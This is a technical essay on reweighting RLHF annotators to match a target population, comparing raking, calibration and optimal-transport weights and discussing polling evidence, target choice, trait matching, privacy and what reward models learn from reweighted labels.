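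### Sinkhorn and raking are the same algorithm

W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan published raking in 1940, and Richard Sinkhorn published his algorithm in 1964. With two traits, raking and Sinkhorn's algorithm are the same procedure, as *Auxiliary information* (2018) notes. Researchers in several fields have reinvented the method. *A review of matrix scaling and Sinkhorn's normal form* (2016) lists other names for it, such as the Furness procedure and, in economics, the RAS method. It also repeats a claim from 1989 that one researcher had collected over 400 papers on the subject.

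Both procedures rescale the rows of a table, then its columns, until both add up correctly. If $s_{ab}$ is the pool's share of people in category $a$ of one trait and category $b$ of another, the results are

$$\text{raking: } R_{ab} = u_a\, s_{ab}\, v_b \qquad\qquad \text{transport: } P_{ij} = u_i\, e^{-C_{ij}/\varepsilon}\, v_j$$

Raking starts from a table of the pool's own make-up, whereas transport starts from a table of similarities between annotators and target cells. Raking on two traits is a regularised transport problem in which the cost of a cell is $-\varepsilon \log s_{ab}$, where $s_{ab}$ is the cell's share of the pool. Combinations that are common in the pool have a low cost and absent ones have an infinite cost, so empty cells stay empty. *On Sinkhorn's Algorithm and Choice Modeling* (2023) warns that convergence is more delicate when the table contains zeros. The transport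 table has no zeros as long as every cost is finite.

In raking, both the row and column totals must match the population, for example its mix of ages and education levels. In a fixed-margin plan, only the column totals describe the population, and the row totals must match the annotators' existing weights. So raking changes the annotators' weights, while a standard Sinkhorn routine leaves them unchanged.

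### Calibration

Raking is a special case of calibration, which chooses weights so that the pool matches the population's average of any list of functions $\phi$ of the traits. Entropy balancing, a common form of calibration, picks the weights closest to the starting weights $q_i$, which are usually equal:

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_i w_i \log\frac{w_i}{q_i} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i w_i\,\phi(z_i) = \sum_j b_j\,\phi(z_j), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

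Barratt and colleagues show that the solution is the raked weights if $\phi$ marks each person's category. But $\phi$ can also include mean age or the share of older women with a degree. Burman and colleagues added calibration equations to transport. These work in much the same way, with the transport weights as the starting point.

Hartman and colleagues show that unbiased calibration requires two things to be independent: the part of people's preferences that no weighted sum of the functions in $\phi$ can explain, and the part of pool membership that no such sum, suitably transformed, can explain. In the example, both depend on the same combination of age and education, so raking fails.

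Kernel balancing avoids choosing by hand which functions of people's traits to match. It describes each person by their similarity to every member of the sample, calculated as $e^{-d^2/b}$, where $d$ is the distance between two people's traits and $b$ sets the scale. It then seeks weights that give the sample the same average similarities as the population. When transport uses squared distances, its starting table contains these same similarities. A thousand annotators would mean a thousand equations, usually too many to satisfy exactly, so the method matches only the most important patterns in the similarities and chooses how many by minimising the worst-case bias. Kernel balancing is therefore an alternative to transport for matching a joint distribution without listing its features.

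Barratt and colleagues also let the user limit each weight, for example to between half and twice an equal share. This prevents extreme weights but leaves some of the bias. In the first example, a limit of twice an equal share would give older people without a degree at most 8% of the weight, though they make up 40% of the population.

### When the extra data is worth having

| Method | Population data | Assumption besides ignorability | A group with no annotators |
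|---|---|---|---|
| Post-stratification | Share of every combination of traits | Every combination occurs in the pool | No weight exists |
| Raking | Share of each category | Interactions between traits don't drive both preferences and pool membership | Stays empty |
| Entropy balancing | Average of each chosen function | The chosen functions capture what matters | Matches averages only |
| Kernel balancing | Records or shares with all traits together | Preferences change smoothly with traits | Similar annotators stand in |
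| Free-source transport | Records or shares with all traits together | Preferences change little over the distance moved | Nearest annotators stand in |

The data that transport requires can be hard to get. A census may record age and education while a separate survey records religion, with no single source covering all three for the same people. Mercer and colleagues faced this problem when they tested matching, which pairs each person in a target sample with the most similar respondent. They combined the Census Bureau's American Community Survey with other surveys and used a statistical model to fill in traits such as voter registration and ideology. A developer using transport on such traits would have to build a similar dataset, and any errors in the modelled associations would carry over into the target.

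Transport adds most when a developer has such a file and wants to match on traits like exact age, income or a score on an attitude scale, where most combinations of values will have no annotator. It also helps when combinations of traits matter and raking on pairs isn't enough. With five or six broad categorical traits and a pool of thousands, I see little reason to prefer it over raking. If every cell has annotators, an unregularised free-source plan that splits ties equally reproduces post-stratification.

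### Dunipace's simulations

Dunipace compared Causal Optimal Transport, which minimises the Sinkhorn divergence, with five other methods. Each simulated study had 512 people with six traits, three of them correlated. Whether a person received treatment depended on all six traits plus noise. The treatment had no effect on anyone, so any nonzero estimate was an error. The outcome was the square of a sum of three traits plus noise, so matching the average of each trait wouldn't necessarily remove the bias.

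The table gives the bias (the average error over 1,000 runs), then the root mean squared error, which also counts random variation. Both are in units of the outcome.

| Method | High overlap | Medium overlap | Low overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | −0.01 / 1.18 | 1.12 / 1.72 | 0.19 / 1.72 |
| Covariate balancing propensity score | 0.24 / 1.12 | 1.20 / 1.72 | 0.45 / 1.42 |
| Stable balancing weights | −0.01 / 1.00 | 0.63 / 1.20 | 0.03 / 1.03 |
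| Synthetic control | 0.36 / 1.63 | 1.19 / 2.05 | 0.64 / 1.75 |
| Nearest-neighbour matching | 0.43 / 0.69 | 0.73 / 0.94 | 0.81 / 1.02 |
| Transport | 0.01 / 0.61 | 0.23 / 0.74 | 0.05 / 0.85 |
| Transport with matched means | 0.01 / 0.42 | −0.03 / 0.43 | 0.00 / 0.41 |

The second and third methods match the average of each trait. Synthetic control builds a stand-in for each person from a mixture of others. Most methods were most biased at medium overlap, where Dunipace gave the noise a skewed distribution that a logistic regression doesn't fit.

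Transport did best when it also matched the means, a hybrid of transport and calibration that cut its total error by 31% to 52%. Nearest-neighbour matching followed by a weighted regression had a lower total error than plain transport at both high overlap (0.56 against 0.61) and low overlap (0.77 against 0.85), but it was much more biased (0.28 against 0.01 at high overlap, and 0.49 against 0.05 at low overlap). Random variation shrinks as a pool grows, so a developer with thousands of annotators should probably care more about the bias. At low overlap, stable balancing weights were also slightly less biased than plain transport.

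Dunipace also measured how close each method came to the ideal weights. A regression with exactly the right form came closer than transport, as did stable balancing weights in small samples when given the correct functions. Nobody knows the right form for modelling how people end up in an annotator pool, so this is a weak argument against transport. But the outcome in the main simulations depended on squares and products of traits, which favours methods that match whole distributions. If preferences are closer to a sum of separate effects, simpler weights would be at less of a disadvantage.

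A test on real patients is closer to the annotator problem, because it uses results from some places to estimate the result in another. Dunipace took a trial of two drugs for bleeding after childbirth at five hospitals, removed one drug's patients from a hospital and replaced them with weighted patients from the other hospitals. The 95% confidence intervals contained the trial's original result in 60% of comparisons for transport, 50% for synthetic control and 20% for logistic regression. Five hospitals and two drugs make only ten comparisons, so transport beat synthetic control by just one, and its 60% is well below the intended 95%.

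### How much bias weighting removes in polls

Unlike simulations, real polls can't include every trait that matters. Mercer and colleagues tested raking, matching, propensity weighting and combinations of these on more than 30,000 interviews from three opt-in online panels. Propensity weighting uses a model's estimate of how likely each person is to be in the sample. They compared the results with 24 benchmarks from high-quality surveys, such as how many Americans smoke or volunteer.

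Before weighting, the estimates were off by 8.4 percentage points on average. Weighting on demographics reduced this to about 7.6. Adding party identification, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity reduced it by another 1.4 points on average, and the best combination of method and sample size reached 6.0. Weighting removed at most about 30% of the bias. The vendors had already filled demographic quotas, so demographic weights had less to correct than they would in a demographically unbalanced annotator pool.

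The choice of method mattered much less. With all the traits, raking left an average bias of 6.3 points at every sample size. Matching, the method in the study closest to transport, left a bias of 7.3 points with 2,000 interviews and 6.0 with at least 5,500. It needed a large sample because each respondent could stand in for only one target person, a limit that a free-source plan doesn't have. Still, the best complex method beat raking by only 0.3 points.

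The benefit of extra traits depended on the question. On political engagement, demographic weights cut the 22.3-point bias by only 2.9 points, while adding the political traits cut it by 11.7. On personal finances, the political traits made the estimates slightly worse. This suggests that recording one attitude closely tied to how annotators judge responses would help more than applying a better algorithm to age and education.

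Some of the remaining error comes from false answers. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) points out that methods for making opt-in surveys representative assume accurate responses. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* found that 8% of opt-in respondents answered "Yes" to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, compared with 1–2% on panels recruited at random. The figure was 19% among Hispanic adults in the opt-in samples. If an annotator pool has the same pattern, giving more weight to a rare group would amplify careless labels and labels from people who lied about belonging to the group.

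Screening doesn't reliably fix the errors that bogus respondents cause. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) tested trap questions, a commercial prescreening system and matching to voter records on 11,114 respondents. Removing bogus respondents generally improved the data, but no single method solved the problem, and matching to voter records increased the error because it threw out valid cases.

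### The cost in precision, and when to recruit

Weighting makes an estimate noisier because it relies more on fewer people. If people's labels vary independently with variance $v$, the variance of their weighted mean is $v\sum_i w_i^2/(\sum_i w_i)^2$. An unweighted mean of $n$ labels has variance $v/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives the effective sample size, which was 6.4 for the pool of eight A and two B annotators. With 98 A annotators and two B annotators, it is 7.8. Hiring more A annotators cannot raise it above 8, because the two B annotators still have half the total weight. Adding two more B annotators to the larger pool raises it to 15.

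Raking is also more precise than matching the full joint distribution. In the first age-and-education example, 100 raked annotators give the same precision as 41 equally weighted ones. With post-stratification or unregularised transport, that number falls to 23, because four people hold 40% of the weight. Entropic regularisation recovers some precision but adds bias. In the pool of ten, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ raises the effective sample size from 6.4 to 8.9 but leaves the estimate at 0.56 instead of 0.50.

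Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the number of annotators. If each of the ten annotators labels one comparison once, exact weighting reduces the root mean squared error only from 0.19 to 0.18. With 1,000 annotators in the same proportions, it reduces the error from 0.12 to 0.02.

Recruiting people at random can balance the recorded traits and also bring in people who would never sign up for a labelling site. Pew Research Center compared three opt-in samples with three panels recruited from random postal addresses, about 5,000 people each, and weighted all six the same way. The average error was 5.8 points for the opt-in samples and 2.6 for the random panels. Among adults under 30, the errors were 11.2 and 3.6 points, respectively. Even the random panels overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, because politically engaged people are more willing to join.

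These benchmarks are mostly facts about people's lives, so errors in preferences could be larger or smaller. But even after weighting, the opt-in samples were on average 3.2 points less accurate than the random panels, whereas the best weights in Mercer and colleagues' tests removed an average of only 2.4 points. I think a developer who can afford new labels would do better to buy them from a few hundred randomly recruited people than from the existing pool, and then apply ordinary weights to the combined data.

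### Predicting labels instead of weighting people

Another approach is to learn how preferences depend on traits, predict each group's preference and average the predictions, weighting each group by its share of the population. In surveys this is called multilevel regression and post-stratification. The multilevel model pulls the estimate for a sparse group towards the estimates for similar groups, so the estimate for a group with two annotators doesn't depend entirely on those two. The method normally requires the population share of every combination of traits. Si and Zhou developed a version that estimates these shares when only the totals for each trait are known. In their simulations, it did as well as raking in large samples and better when many combinations had few respondents.

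Mercer and colleagues note that this approach needs a separate model for each question, which makes it awkward for surveys on many topics. A reward model could handle all comparisons at once if it received the annotator's traits $z$ along with the prompt and response. The predicted population preference would be

$$\hat p = \sum_z t(z)\,\sigma\big(r(x,y_1,z) - r(x,y_2,z)\big)$$

where $t(z)$ is the population share of people with those traits. The result is only as good as the predictions. Chen and colleagues found that adding demographics to a model of PRISM ratings slightly lowered its accuracy, which suggests that existing datasets are too small or too noisy to teach a model these differences well.

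Prediction still requires a guess about missing groups. If fitted to the pool without older non-graduates, a model in which age and education have separate effects on the log-odds would predict that 10% of that group prefer response 1. The population estimate would then be 44%, compared with 56% from transport and 40% from raking, and there is no way to tell from the labels in the pool which is right.

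Weights and predictions also work together. Yang and Kim (2020), in *Statistical Data Integration in Survey Sampling*, review methods that predict missing answers from traits and then add a correction based on the prediction errors. For annotators with predicted preference rates $\hat m(z)$, this gives

$$\hat p = \sum_j b_j\,\hat m(z_j) + \sum_i w_i\big[y_i - \hat m(z_i)\big]$$

This estimate is doubly robust, so it has the same protection against errors in either the weights or the prediction model that Burman and colleagues got by adding an outcome model to their weights. In the two-group example with regularised transport at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the weighted estimate is 0.56 when the true value is 0.50. Adding a model that predicts rates of 65% and 35%, when the true ones are 70% and 30%, brings the estimate to 0.516 and reduces the error from 6.4 points to 1.6. In Dunipace's simulations,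 however, such a correction hardly changed the transport estimates, because the weights had already balanced the traits that the prediction model used.

### Filling the gaps with AI labels

AI models can also supply labels cheaply, but a model asked to answer as a member of a group may do it badly. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that AI-generated respondents estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. AI-generated respondents also tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*). Weighting such labels to match the population would correct each group's share but leave the exaggerated differences in place.

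A safer method uses human labels to measure the AI's errors. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, have an AI judge label a large set of $N$ comparisons, as well as a smaller set of $n$ that people have already labelled. They compute the DPO loss on the large set and subtract the average difference between the AI's and the people's labels on the small one:

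$$L = \frac1N\sum_{k \in \text{AI set}} \ell_k(\hat y_k) \;-\; \frac1n\sum_{k \in \text{human set}} \omega_k\big[\ell_k(\hat y_k) - \ell_k(y_k)\big]$$

Here $\hat y_k$ is the AI's label and $y_k$ is the person's. The factor $\omega_k$ is a density ratio for the responses rather than the people, and it corrects for the two sets of responses having come from different language models. In tests on sentiment, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, the method came close to training on all the available clean labels, although a model used in place of people produced some of those labels.

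The correction moves the AI's labels towards those of the people who supplied the human labels. Suppose the AI judge prefers response 1 in 80% of cases and the unweighted annotator pool prefers it in 62%, while the population is evenly split. The corrected rate is 62%, which removes the AI's bias but leaves the bias from the pool's composition. Multiplying each term in the second sum by the annotator's weight would bring the rate to 50%. If a group has no human labels, the AI's labels can't be corrected for that group, so the developer still has to recruit some of its members.

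## Whom should the weights represent, and which traits should be matched?

Every method of weighting annotators needs the make-up of a target population as an input, which the mathematics can't supply. In the earlier comparison, 70% of people under 40 and 30% of older people prefer response A. If people under 40 make up 40% of a country's adults, 46% of adults prefer A. If they make up 65% of a chatbot's users, 56% of users prefer it. Both figures are correct, but with $\beta = 0.1$, a reward model built for the country cuts the language model's odds of giving A over B to a fifth, while one built for the users raises them 11-fold.

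### Adults, users, people affected or the world

A country's adults are the easiest target to describe, because a census counts them. Sana and colleagues chose American adults and set quotas for seven traits: ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. They drew a panel of 145 PRISM participants that met every quota, but only 56 were in the study's American group, and 27 were in the British one. They accepted this mix to get a large enough pool, which in effect assumes that, for example, a retired British Protestant would choose as a retired American Protestant would.

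A company may prefer weights that represent its users, but it has to decide whether someone who sends a hundred messages a day counts once or a hundred times. The user base also changes in response to the product. If people who dislike the answers leave, weighting to match the remaining users will favour the tastes of people who already liked the answers.

*Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026), written after a UC Berkeley workshop on public feedback for AI, discusses several groups that researchers treat as "the public": users, study participants, poll respondents and anyone who wants to report a problem. People who post on Reddit's ChatGPT forum are at best a sample of ChatGPT users. Academic studies typically pay participants up to $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 American states, and the workshop's attendees were unsure how that affects who takes part. The choice of group can also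 reverse the result. In polls that one speaker presented, AI experts and users of Anthropic's Claude were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative.

AI systems affect many people who never use them, such as job applicants whose CVs an employer screens with one. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes research that seeks legitimate input from the populations that AI systems affect. These populations are an attractive target for the weights in principle, but nobody has a list of the people in them, so the population shares would be guesses.

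For a system used worldwide, the target might be everyone. The same paper cites a study of 15,000 people, in representative samples from five countries, whose preferences varied substantially more than language models' responses did. Weighting each person equally would give India and China together over a third of the total weight, while weighting each country equally would give a person in a small country far more influence than a person in a large one.

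### What the annotators are for

Whether the annotator pool should resemble any population depends on why the developer consults annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for them. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold authority, which means that their decision gives the developer a reason to comply even if the developer disagrees.

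Coyne suggests a role for each of four kinds of question. The last column draws out what this implies for weighting.

| Question | Annotators' role | Population weights |
|---|---|---|
| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Extending the designers' judgement, perhaps with evidence about customers | Not needed, except to learn what customers like |
| Is this medication dosage correct? | Evidence about a fact | Unsuitable; choose people who know |
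| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? | Evidence about a community's views | Suitable |
| Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or refuse? | Authority | Suitable, but random selection is better |

If annotators are meant to extend the designers' judgement, a skewed pool isn't a fault. OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and Coyne notes that they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off when choosing contractors. Reweighting such a pool by age and religion would give more influence to older, more religious contractors who agree with the researchers. These contractors' labels would be a poor guide to what other older, religious people want.

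Weights are better suited to estimating a community's opinions than to giving annotators authority. An opinion estimate loses precision when one annotator stands in for ten people, but it can still be unbiased. Coyne argues that annotators could have authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the population and the developer consents to it. Coyne also observes that people more readily accept such power in a representative group than in one randomly chosen individual. In the earlier age-and-education example, post-stratification gave 4% of the annotators 40% of the weight, which seems closer to giving power to a few individuals than to a representative group.

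A developer could still advertise such a model as reflecting the public's choices. Coyne calls a mismatch between the public description and the actual process "misattribution", and warns that it may make the annotators seem responsible for harmful outputs instead of the developer.

### Expertise and outvoted minorities

Coyne recommends separate pipelines for separate qualities, since one comparison can involve accuracy, tone and politics at once. A developer who applies population weights to every quality will dilute pharmacists' votes on dosages. Proportional weights can also be wrong for questions about harm. If only people in a certain situation can foresee how an answer would hurt them, the pool needs a wide range of people, and a group that makes up 1% of the population may need far more than 1% of the total weight.

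Even on questions of value, a perfectly representative pool can leave a minority outvoted. Suppose a minority group makes up a tenth of the population, and 5% of its members prefer response 1, compared with 60% of everyone else. Response 1 wins with 54.5%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the language model's odds of giving it rise sixfold. The minority would need 18% of the weight, nearly twice its population share, for the two responses to tie.

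Coyne uses "majoritarian collapse" to mean a failure to take minority preferences into account when ethics requires it. Coyne blames this partly on developers who remove dissenting annotators or treat their views as noise and average them out. Keeping dissenters in the pool would help, but the minority in this example loses even though no one is removed. The developer could choose to give the group an 18% share. A transport plan can match that share as easily as a census figure, but the weights would then no longer represent the population, and the developer should say so.

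No neutral rule for combining preferences would settle whom the weights should represent or which traits should be matched. *Representative Social Choice* (2024), from the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), studies collective decisions based on a finite sample of people and issues. It proves impossibility theorems like Kenneth Arrow's, which showed that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, and better sampling doesn't remove that problem.

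### Demographic or attitudinal matching

Once developers have chosen a target population, they have to decide which traits to match. Demographic traits are easy to record and well covered by official statistics, but they predict individual labels poorly and may not capture people's values. *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of how people judge online comments about "cancelling", gave annotators a questionnaire that scores five moral foundations. It found no statistically significant relationship between those scores and gender, age or stakeholder type. Some groups had few annotators, so the study could have missed a modest relationship, but developers can't assume that matching on age and gender also matches moral outlook.

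Matching on attitudes can change a survey's estimates. When Mercer and colleagues weighted online samples by demographics alone, the balance of Democrats and Republicans hardly changed. Adding political variables to raking lowered estimated support for the Affordable Care Act from 51% to 46%.

Matching is difficult in practice because annotators and the target population have to answer the same question. Of the four harmful-language datasets that Maurer and colleagues analysed, one records political ideology, another political affiliation and a third moral foundations, while the fourth records no attitudes. Only gender and age appear in all four. Developers who want to match on attitudes should therefore copy the wording of a reference survey before they start collecting labels. They should ask these questions before annotators see any instructions, because the instructions might influence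 the answers.

Attitudes change faster than most demographic shares. In Pew Research Center's *NPORS Party ID, Ages 18-29*, the share of young American adults who were Republican or leaned Republican was 38% in 2023, 47% in 2024 and 38% again in 2026. Some of this change may be sampling error, because young people are only a fraction of each sample. But if the figures are accurate, a developer who used the 2024 figure in 2026 would give young Republicans about 24% too much weight.

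People can also misreport their attitudes, and weighting may give them a reason to. If annotators learn that a vendor pays more for a scarce viewpoint, some will claim to hold it.

Matching on attitudes very close to the preferences themselves raises a deeper problem. According to the polling company YouGov, Pew linked the success of the most accurate online sample in one comparison of samples to its use of party and ideology, but remarked that surveys normally treat these as outcomes. Matching the population's share of people who prefer response A to response B would remove all the bias on that pair, but anyone who knew that share wouldn't need the annotators. The useful attitudes are therefore those that affect preferences in many comparisons and appear in surveys often enough that their population shares are known.

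If no existing survey includes the right question, a developer can ask it of a small random sample of the population, weight that sample by demographics and use the result as the target. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points, or more after weighting.

### Where the population shares come from

For the United States, several surveys can supply targets:

| Survey | Traits |
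|---|---|
| American Community Survey | Age, sex, education, race, region, country of birth |
| Supplements to the Current Population Survey | Voter registration, volunteering |
| National Public Opinion Reference Survey (NPORS) | Party, religion, frequency of internet use |
| General Social Survey; Religious Landscape Study | Partisanship, ideology or religion |
| Cooperative Congressional Election Study | Party, income, religion and church attendance, along with demographics |

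Pew Research Center (2026) combines such sources for its own panel. It weights by demographics, including how long immigrants have lived in the country, and by volunteering, internet use, religion and party affiliation. These traits are a sensible starting list for annotators, who may be unusual in similar ways.

Internet use is an especially relevant trait to match when annotators work online. In Pew Research Center's *National Public Opinion Reference Survey (NPORS)*, 44% of American adults in 2026 used the internet almost constantly and 41% several times a day. Another 9% went online daily or several times a week, and 5% did so less often or not at all. An online annotator pool will have almost nobody from that 5%. According to Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey Methodology* (2026), nearly half of the 5,511 respondents answered on paper, which helps the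 survey reach people whom a labelling website would miss. Pew publishes the dataset, so a developer can see how party, religion and internet use occur together, which transport requires. Pew also warns that the way people take a survey can affect their answers about politics and religion, so a developer who copies the survey's wording may still not get comparable answers.

Recording these traits puts annotators at risk. Sana and colleagues acknowledge concerns about privacy and misuse, and they used only de-identified participant numbers and public population statistics. But removing names isn't enough when many traits are recorded. If 1,000 annotators answer twelve yes-or-no questions and every combination of answers is equally common, about 78% of them will have a combination that no one else has. An employer who knows a few of a worker's answers could identify that worker's record and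 learn the rest.

The law also limits collection. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to data on ethnicity, religion, political opinions and health, and explicit consent is one of the few grounds for processing it. That consent is doubtful if workers fear losing the job by refusing. A vendor could keep the trait data, compute the weights and give the developer only the weights, though the developer could still guess from a very large weight that someone belongs to a rare group.

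Annotators should be able to decline to answer questions about their traits. Sana and colleagues allowed "Prefer not to say" and set no quota for it. But the weights can't correct for a trait that an annotator withholds. If religious annotators decline more often than others, the pool will seem to have fewer of them than it does, and those who do answer will get too much weight.

### Who stands in for an absent group

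The choice of transport cost matters most for people with no exact counterpart in the pool, and they can be the majority. Hartman and colleagues compared a Pew poll of 2,052 voters with 44,932 voters in the Cooperative Congressional Election Study. When they used eight traits in full detail, 86% of the trait combinations in the larger survey were missing from the poll, and 68% of the larger survey's voters had one of these missing combinations.

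Here is a pool without older rural annotators:

| | Population | Pool | Prefer response 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger urban | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Younger rural | 10% | 15% | 70% |
| Older urban | 30% | 25% | 30% |
| Older rural | 20% | 0% | Unknown |

The three groups with annotators contribute 40 percentage points to the population's rate, so the true rate lies between 40% and 60%, depending on what older rural people want. An unregularised free-source plan gives older rural people's weight to the nearest annotators, who are either older urban people, who differ in location, or younger rural people, who differ in age. Suppose the younger annotators are all 35, the older ones are all 65, and the developer uses squared distance.

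| Coding of the traits | Cost of age mismatch | Cost of place mismatch | Who gets the weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age in standard deviations, place as 0 or 1 | 5.3 | 1 | Older urban | 46% |
| Both in standard deviations | 5.3 | 7.8 | Younger rural | 54% |
| Both as categories, one column per category | 2 | 2 | Both, split equally among annotators | 49% |

All three codings are defensible, and the choice among them determines which response wins. With $\beta = 0.1$, the language model's odds of giving response 1 are about 25 times higher under the second coding than under the first.

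The second coding favours younger rural annotators for a poor reason. Dividing a yes-or-no trait by its standard deviation makes the penalty for a mismatch $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the share of annotators who have the trait. The penalty for a mismatch on place is large here only because the developer recruited few rural people. *MultiObjMatch* (2024), a paper on matching software, warns that the standard Mahalanobis distance can give rare yes-or-no traits undue influence in this way. In the example, that distance also puts the weight on younger rural annotators. The software's default is a rank-based version, which penalises the two mismatches equally. Hartman and colleagues avoid the problem by using the third coding for categories.

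Equal costs remove the effect of chance in recruitment, but they still assume that age and place matter equally, which is unlikely to be true for every prompt. Older urban annotators are probably better stand-ins on pensions, and younger rural ones on the closure of a village school. Entropic regularisation would divide the weight between the two groups, but the costs would still determine the proportions. Dunipace lists the method's sensitivity to the choice of cost as an open question. A developer can at least compute the weights under several reasonable distances and see in which comparisons the preferred response changes.

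### Learning the distance from labels

A developer could use the labels to estimate how much each trait matters, instead of guessing. *MALTS* (Parikh, Rudin and Volfovsky, 2018) stretches each trait according to how much it helps predict the outcome, so that people who differ on an important trait end up far apart. *Variable Importance Matching for Causal Inference* (Lanners, Parikh and colleagues, 2023) presents a simpler version that scales to many traits. It predicts the outcome with LASSO, a form of linear regression that sets the coefficients of unhelpful traits to zero, and uses the absolute size of each coefficient to set how much a mismatch on that trait counts.

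In the rural example, being older lowers the rate of preferring response 1 by 30 points in the pool's labels, and being rural raises it by 10. An age mismatch therefore counts as a distance of 0.30 and a place mismatch as 0.10, so the weight for older rural people goes to older urban annotators, and the estimate is 46%. If the two effects add up, 40% of older rural people prefer response 1 and the true rate is 48%. The 2-point error is the 20% of weight that moved times the distance of 0.10.

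This follows from a theorem in the same paper. If preferences are linear in the traits and the costs are the true coefficients, the distance between two people is at least as large as the difference between their expected labels. The steepness $L$ in the earlier bound on the mismatch error is then at most 1, so the average transport distance is an upper limit on the bias in percentage points.

Chance patterns in the labels can shape the distance and then reappear in the estimate. To avoid this, Lanners and colleagues learn the distance on one part of the data, match people in the rest, and then swap the parts. A developer should split by annotator as well as by comparison. Otherwise, one person's labels could fall in both parts, and that person's quirks would affect both the distance and the estimate.

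Even after the data are split, a worse circularity remains, because the labels that define similarity come from the unrepresentative pool that the weights are supposed to correct. The estimate of how much age matters in the countryside uses no labels from older rural people. If they prefer response 1 at a rate of 90%, the true population rate is 58%, and the learned distance has matched them to the wrong stand-ins despite its apparent precision. Screening makes this worse. If a developer has hired only people who agree with its staff, traits that divide the public may seem not to matter among the annotators, and LASSO may drop those traits from the distance.

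More flexible models also have to extrapolate to combinations of traits that no annotator has. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026), for example, learns a position for each annotator's combination of traits, moving annotators who disagree further apart and those who label alike closer together. With 2,316 annotators in one dataset and 4,408 in another, it can pick up effects specific to a combination, such as being both older and rural.

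A learned distance also depends on the question. *Double Variable Importance Matching to Estimate Distinct Causal Effects on Event Probability* (2026) builds two distances from the same traits, one for whether an event happens and one for when. Preference labels cover thousands of questions, so a developer could learn one distance for politics and another for health advice. An annotator's influence would then vary by topic. This is reasonable for estimating opinion but harder to explain to people who expect one vote each. Averaging over topics gives a single set of weights, but a trait that matters a lot on a few contested prompts may then have little effect on those weights.

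A pilot sample from outside the pool could avoid the circularity. The developer could have fifty older rural people judge the same contested prompts as the pool's annotators, then check whether their choices are closer to those of older urban or younger rural annotators. Their judgments would also fill the empty cell, so the developer would no longer need a stand-in on those prompts.

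## What does a reward model learn from correctly reweighted labels?

Suppose the developer has chosen the right target population, the pool includes every kind of person in it, annotators choose as their peers would, and the weights are exact. The reward model then learns how often people in the population prefer each response, but not how strongly, so it can give a higher score to the response that serves them worse on average.

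Suppose many annotators compare the same two responses, and let $p_w$ be the weighted share who prefer the first. As with unweighted labels, a sufficiently flexible reward model learns a score gap equal to the log-odds of that share, $\Delta = \log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w}$. If the weights are exact, $p_w$ matches the population's preference rate apart from sampling noise. Weighting can therefore at best reproduce the reward model that a representative pool of annotators would have given.

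### Many mild preferences against a few strong ones

Suppose 75% of a population favour response 1 by 1 unit of utility, and 25% favour response 2 by 4 units. Each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with their own utilities as the scores. People in the majority then choose response 1 in 73.1% of their labels, and people in the minority do so in 1.8%:

$$p = 0.75\,\sigma(1) + 0.25\,\sigma(-4) = 0.553, \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{0.553}{0.447} = +0.21, \qquad \text{mean utility gap} = 0.75 \times 1 - 0.25 \times 4 = -0.25$$

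The reward model scores response 1 0.21 higher than response 2, although response 2's mean utility is 0.25 higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, this score gap raises the language model's odds of giving response 1 about eightfold. A score gap equal to the mean utility gap would have reduced those odds to a twelfth of their original value.

Once a preference is clear, making it stronger hardly changes the labels. If the minority's preference for response 2 were twice as strong, at 8 units, they would choose it in 99.97% of labels instead of 98.2%. The overall rate for response 1 would fall only from 55.3% to 54.8%, while the mean utility gap would fall from −0.25 to −1.25.

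This may not be a fault. A "unit of utility" in this model only describes how consistently someone chooses, so the model can't distinguish carelessness from indifference or stubbornness from strong feeling. Asking people how strongly they feel also has problems. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used a sliding scale in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* partly so that participants could express intensity, but they acknowledge that such ratings are harder to compare between people than rankings are.

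### Why anonymous labels cannot reveal the average

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) argues that average utility is still the natural target for a single model serving different types of people. Choices reveal each person's utilities only up to an added constant, since adding 10 to all of one person's utilities changes none of that person's choices. But it can change who counts as worst off, so a rule such as "maximise the utility of the worst-off person" has no definite answer. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of people's utilities (plus a constant) avoid this problem. They also say that the choice of rule is ultimately a social and policy question.

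They then prove that anonymous labels aren't enough to learn even how responses rank by average utility, extending earlier results by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell and by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang. In the example population, 55.3% of labels favour response 1. The same would be true of a second population in which everyone favours response 1 by 0.21 units, so no number of anonymous labels is enough to distinguish the two populations. But response 1 has the higher average utility only in the second. Both populations could also have the same mix of ages, religions and education, so matching on traits wouldn't help.

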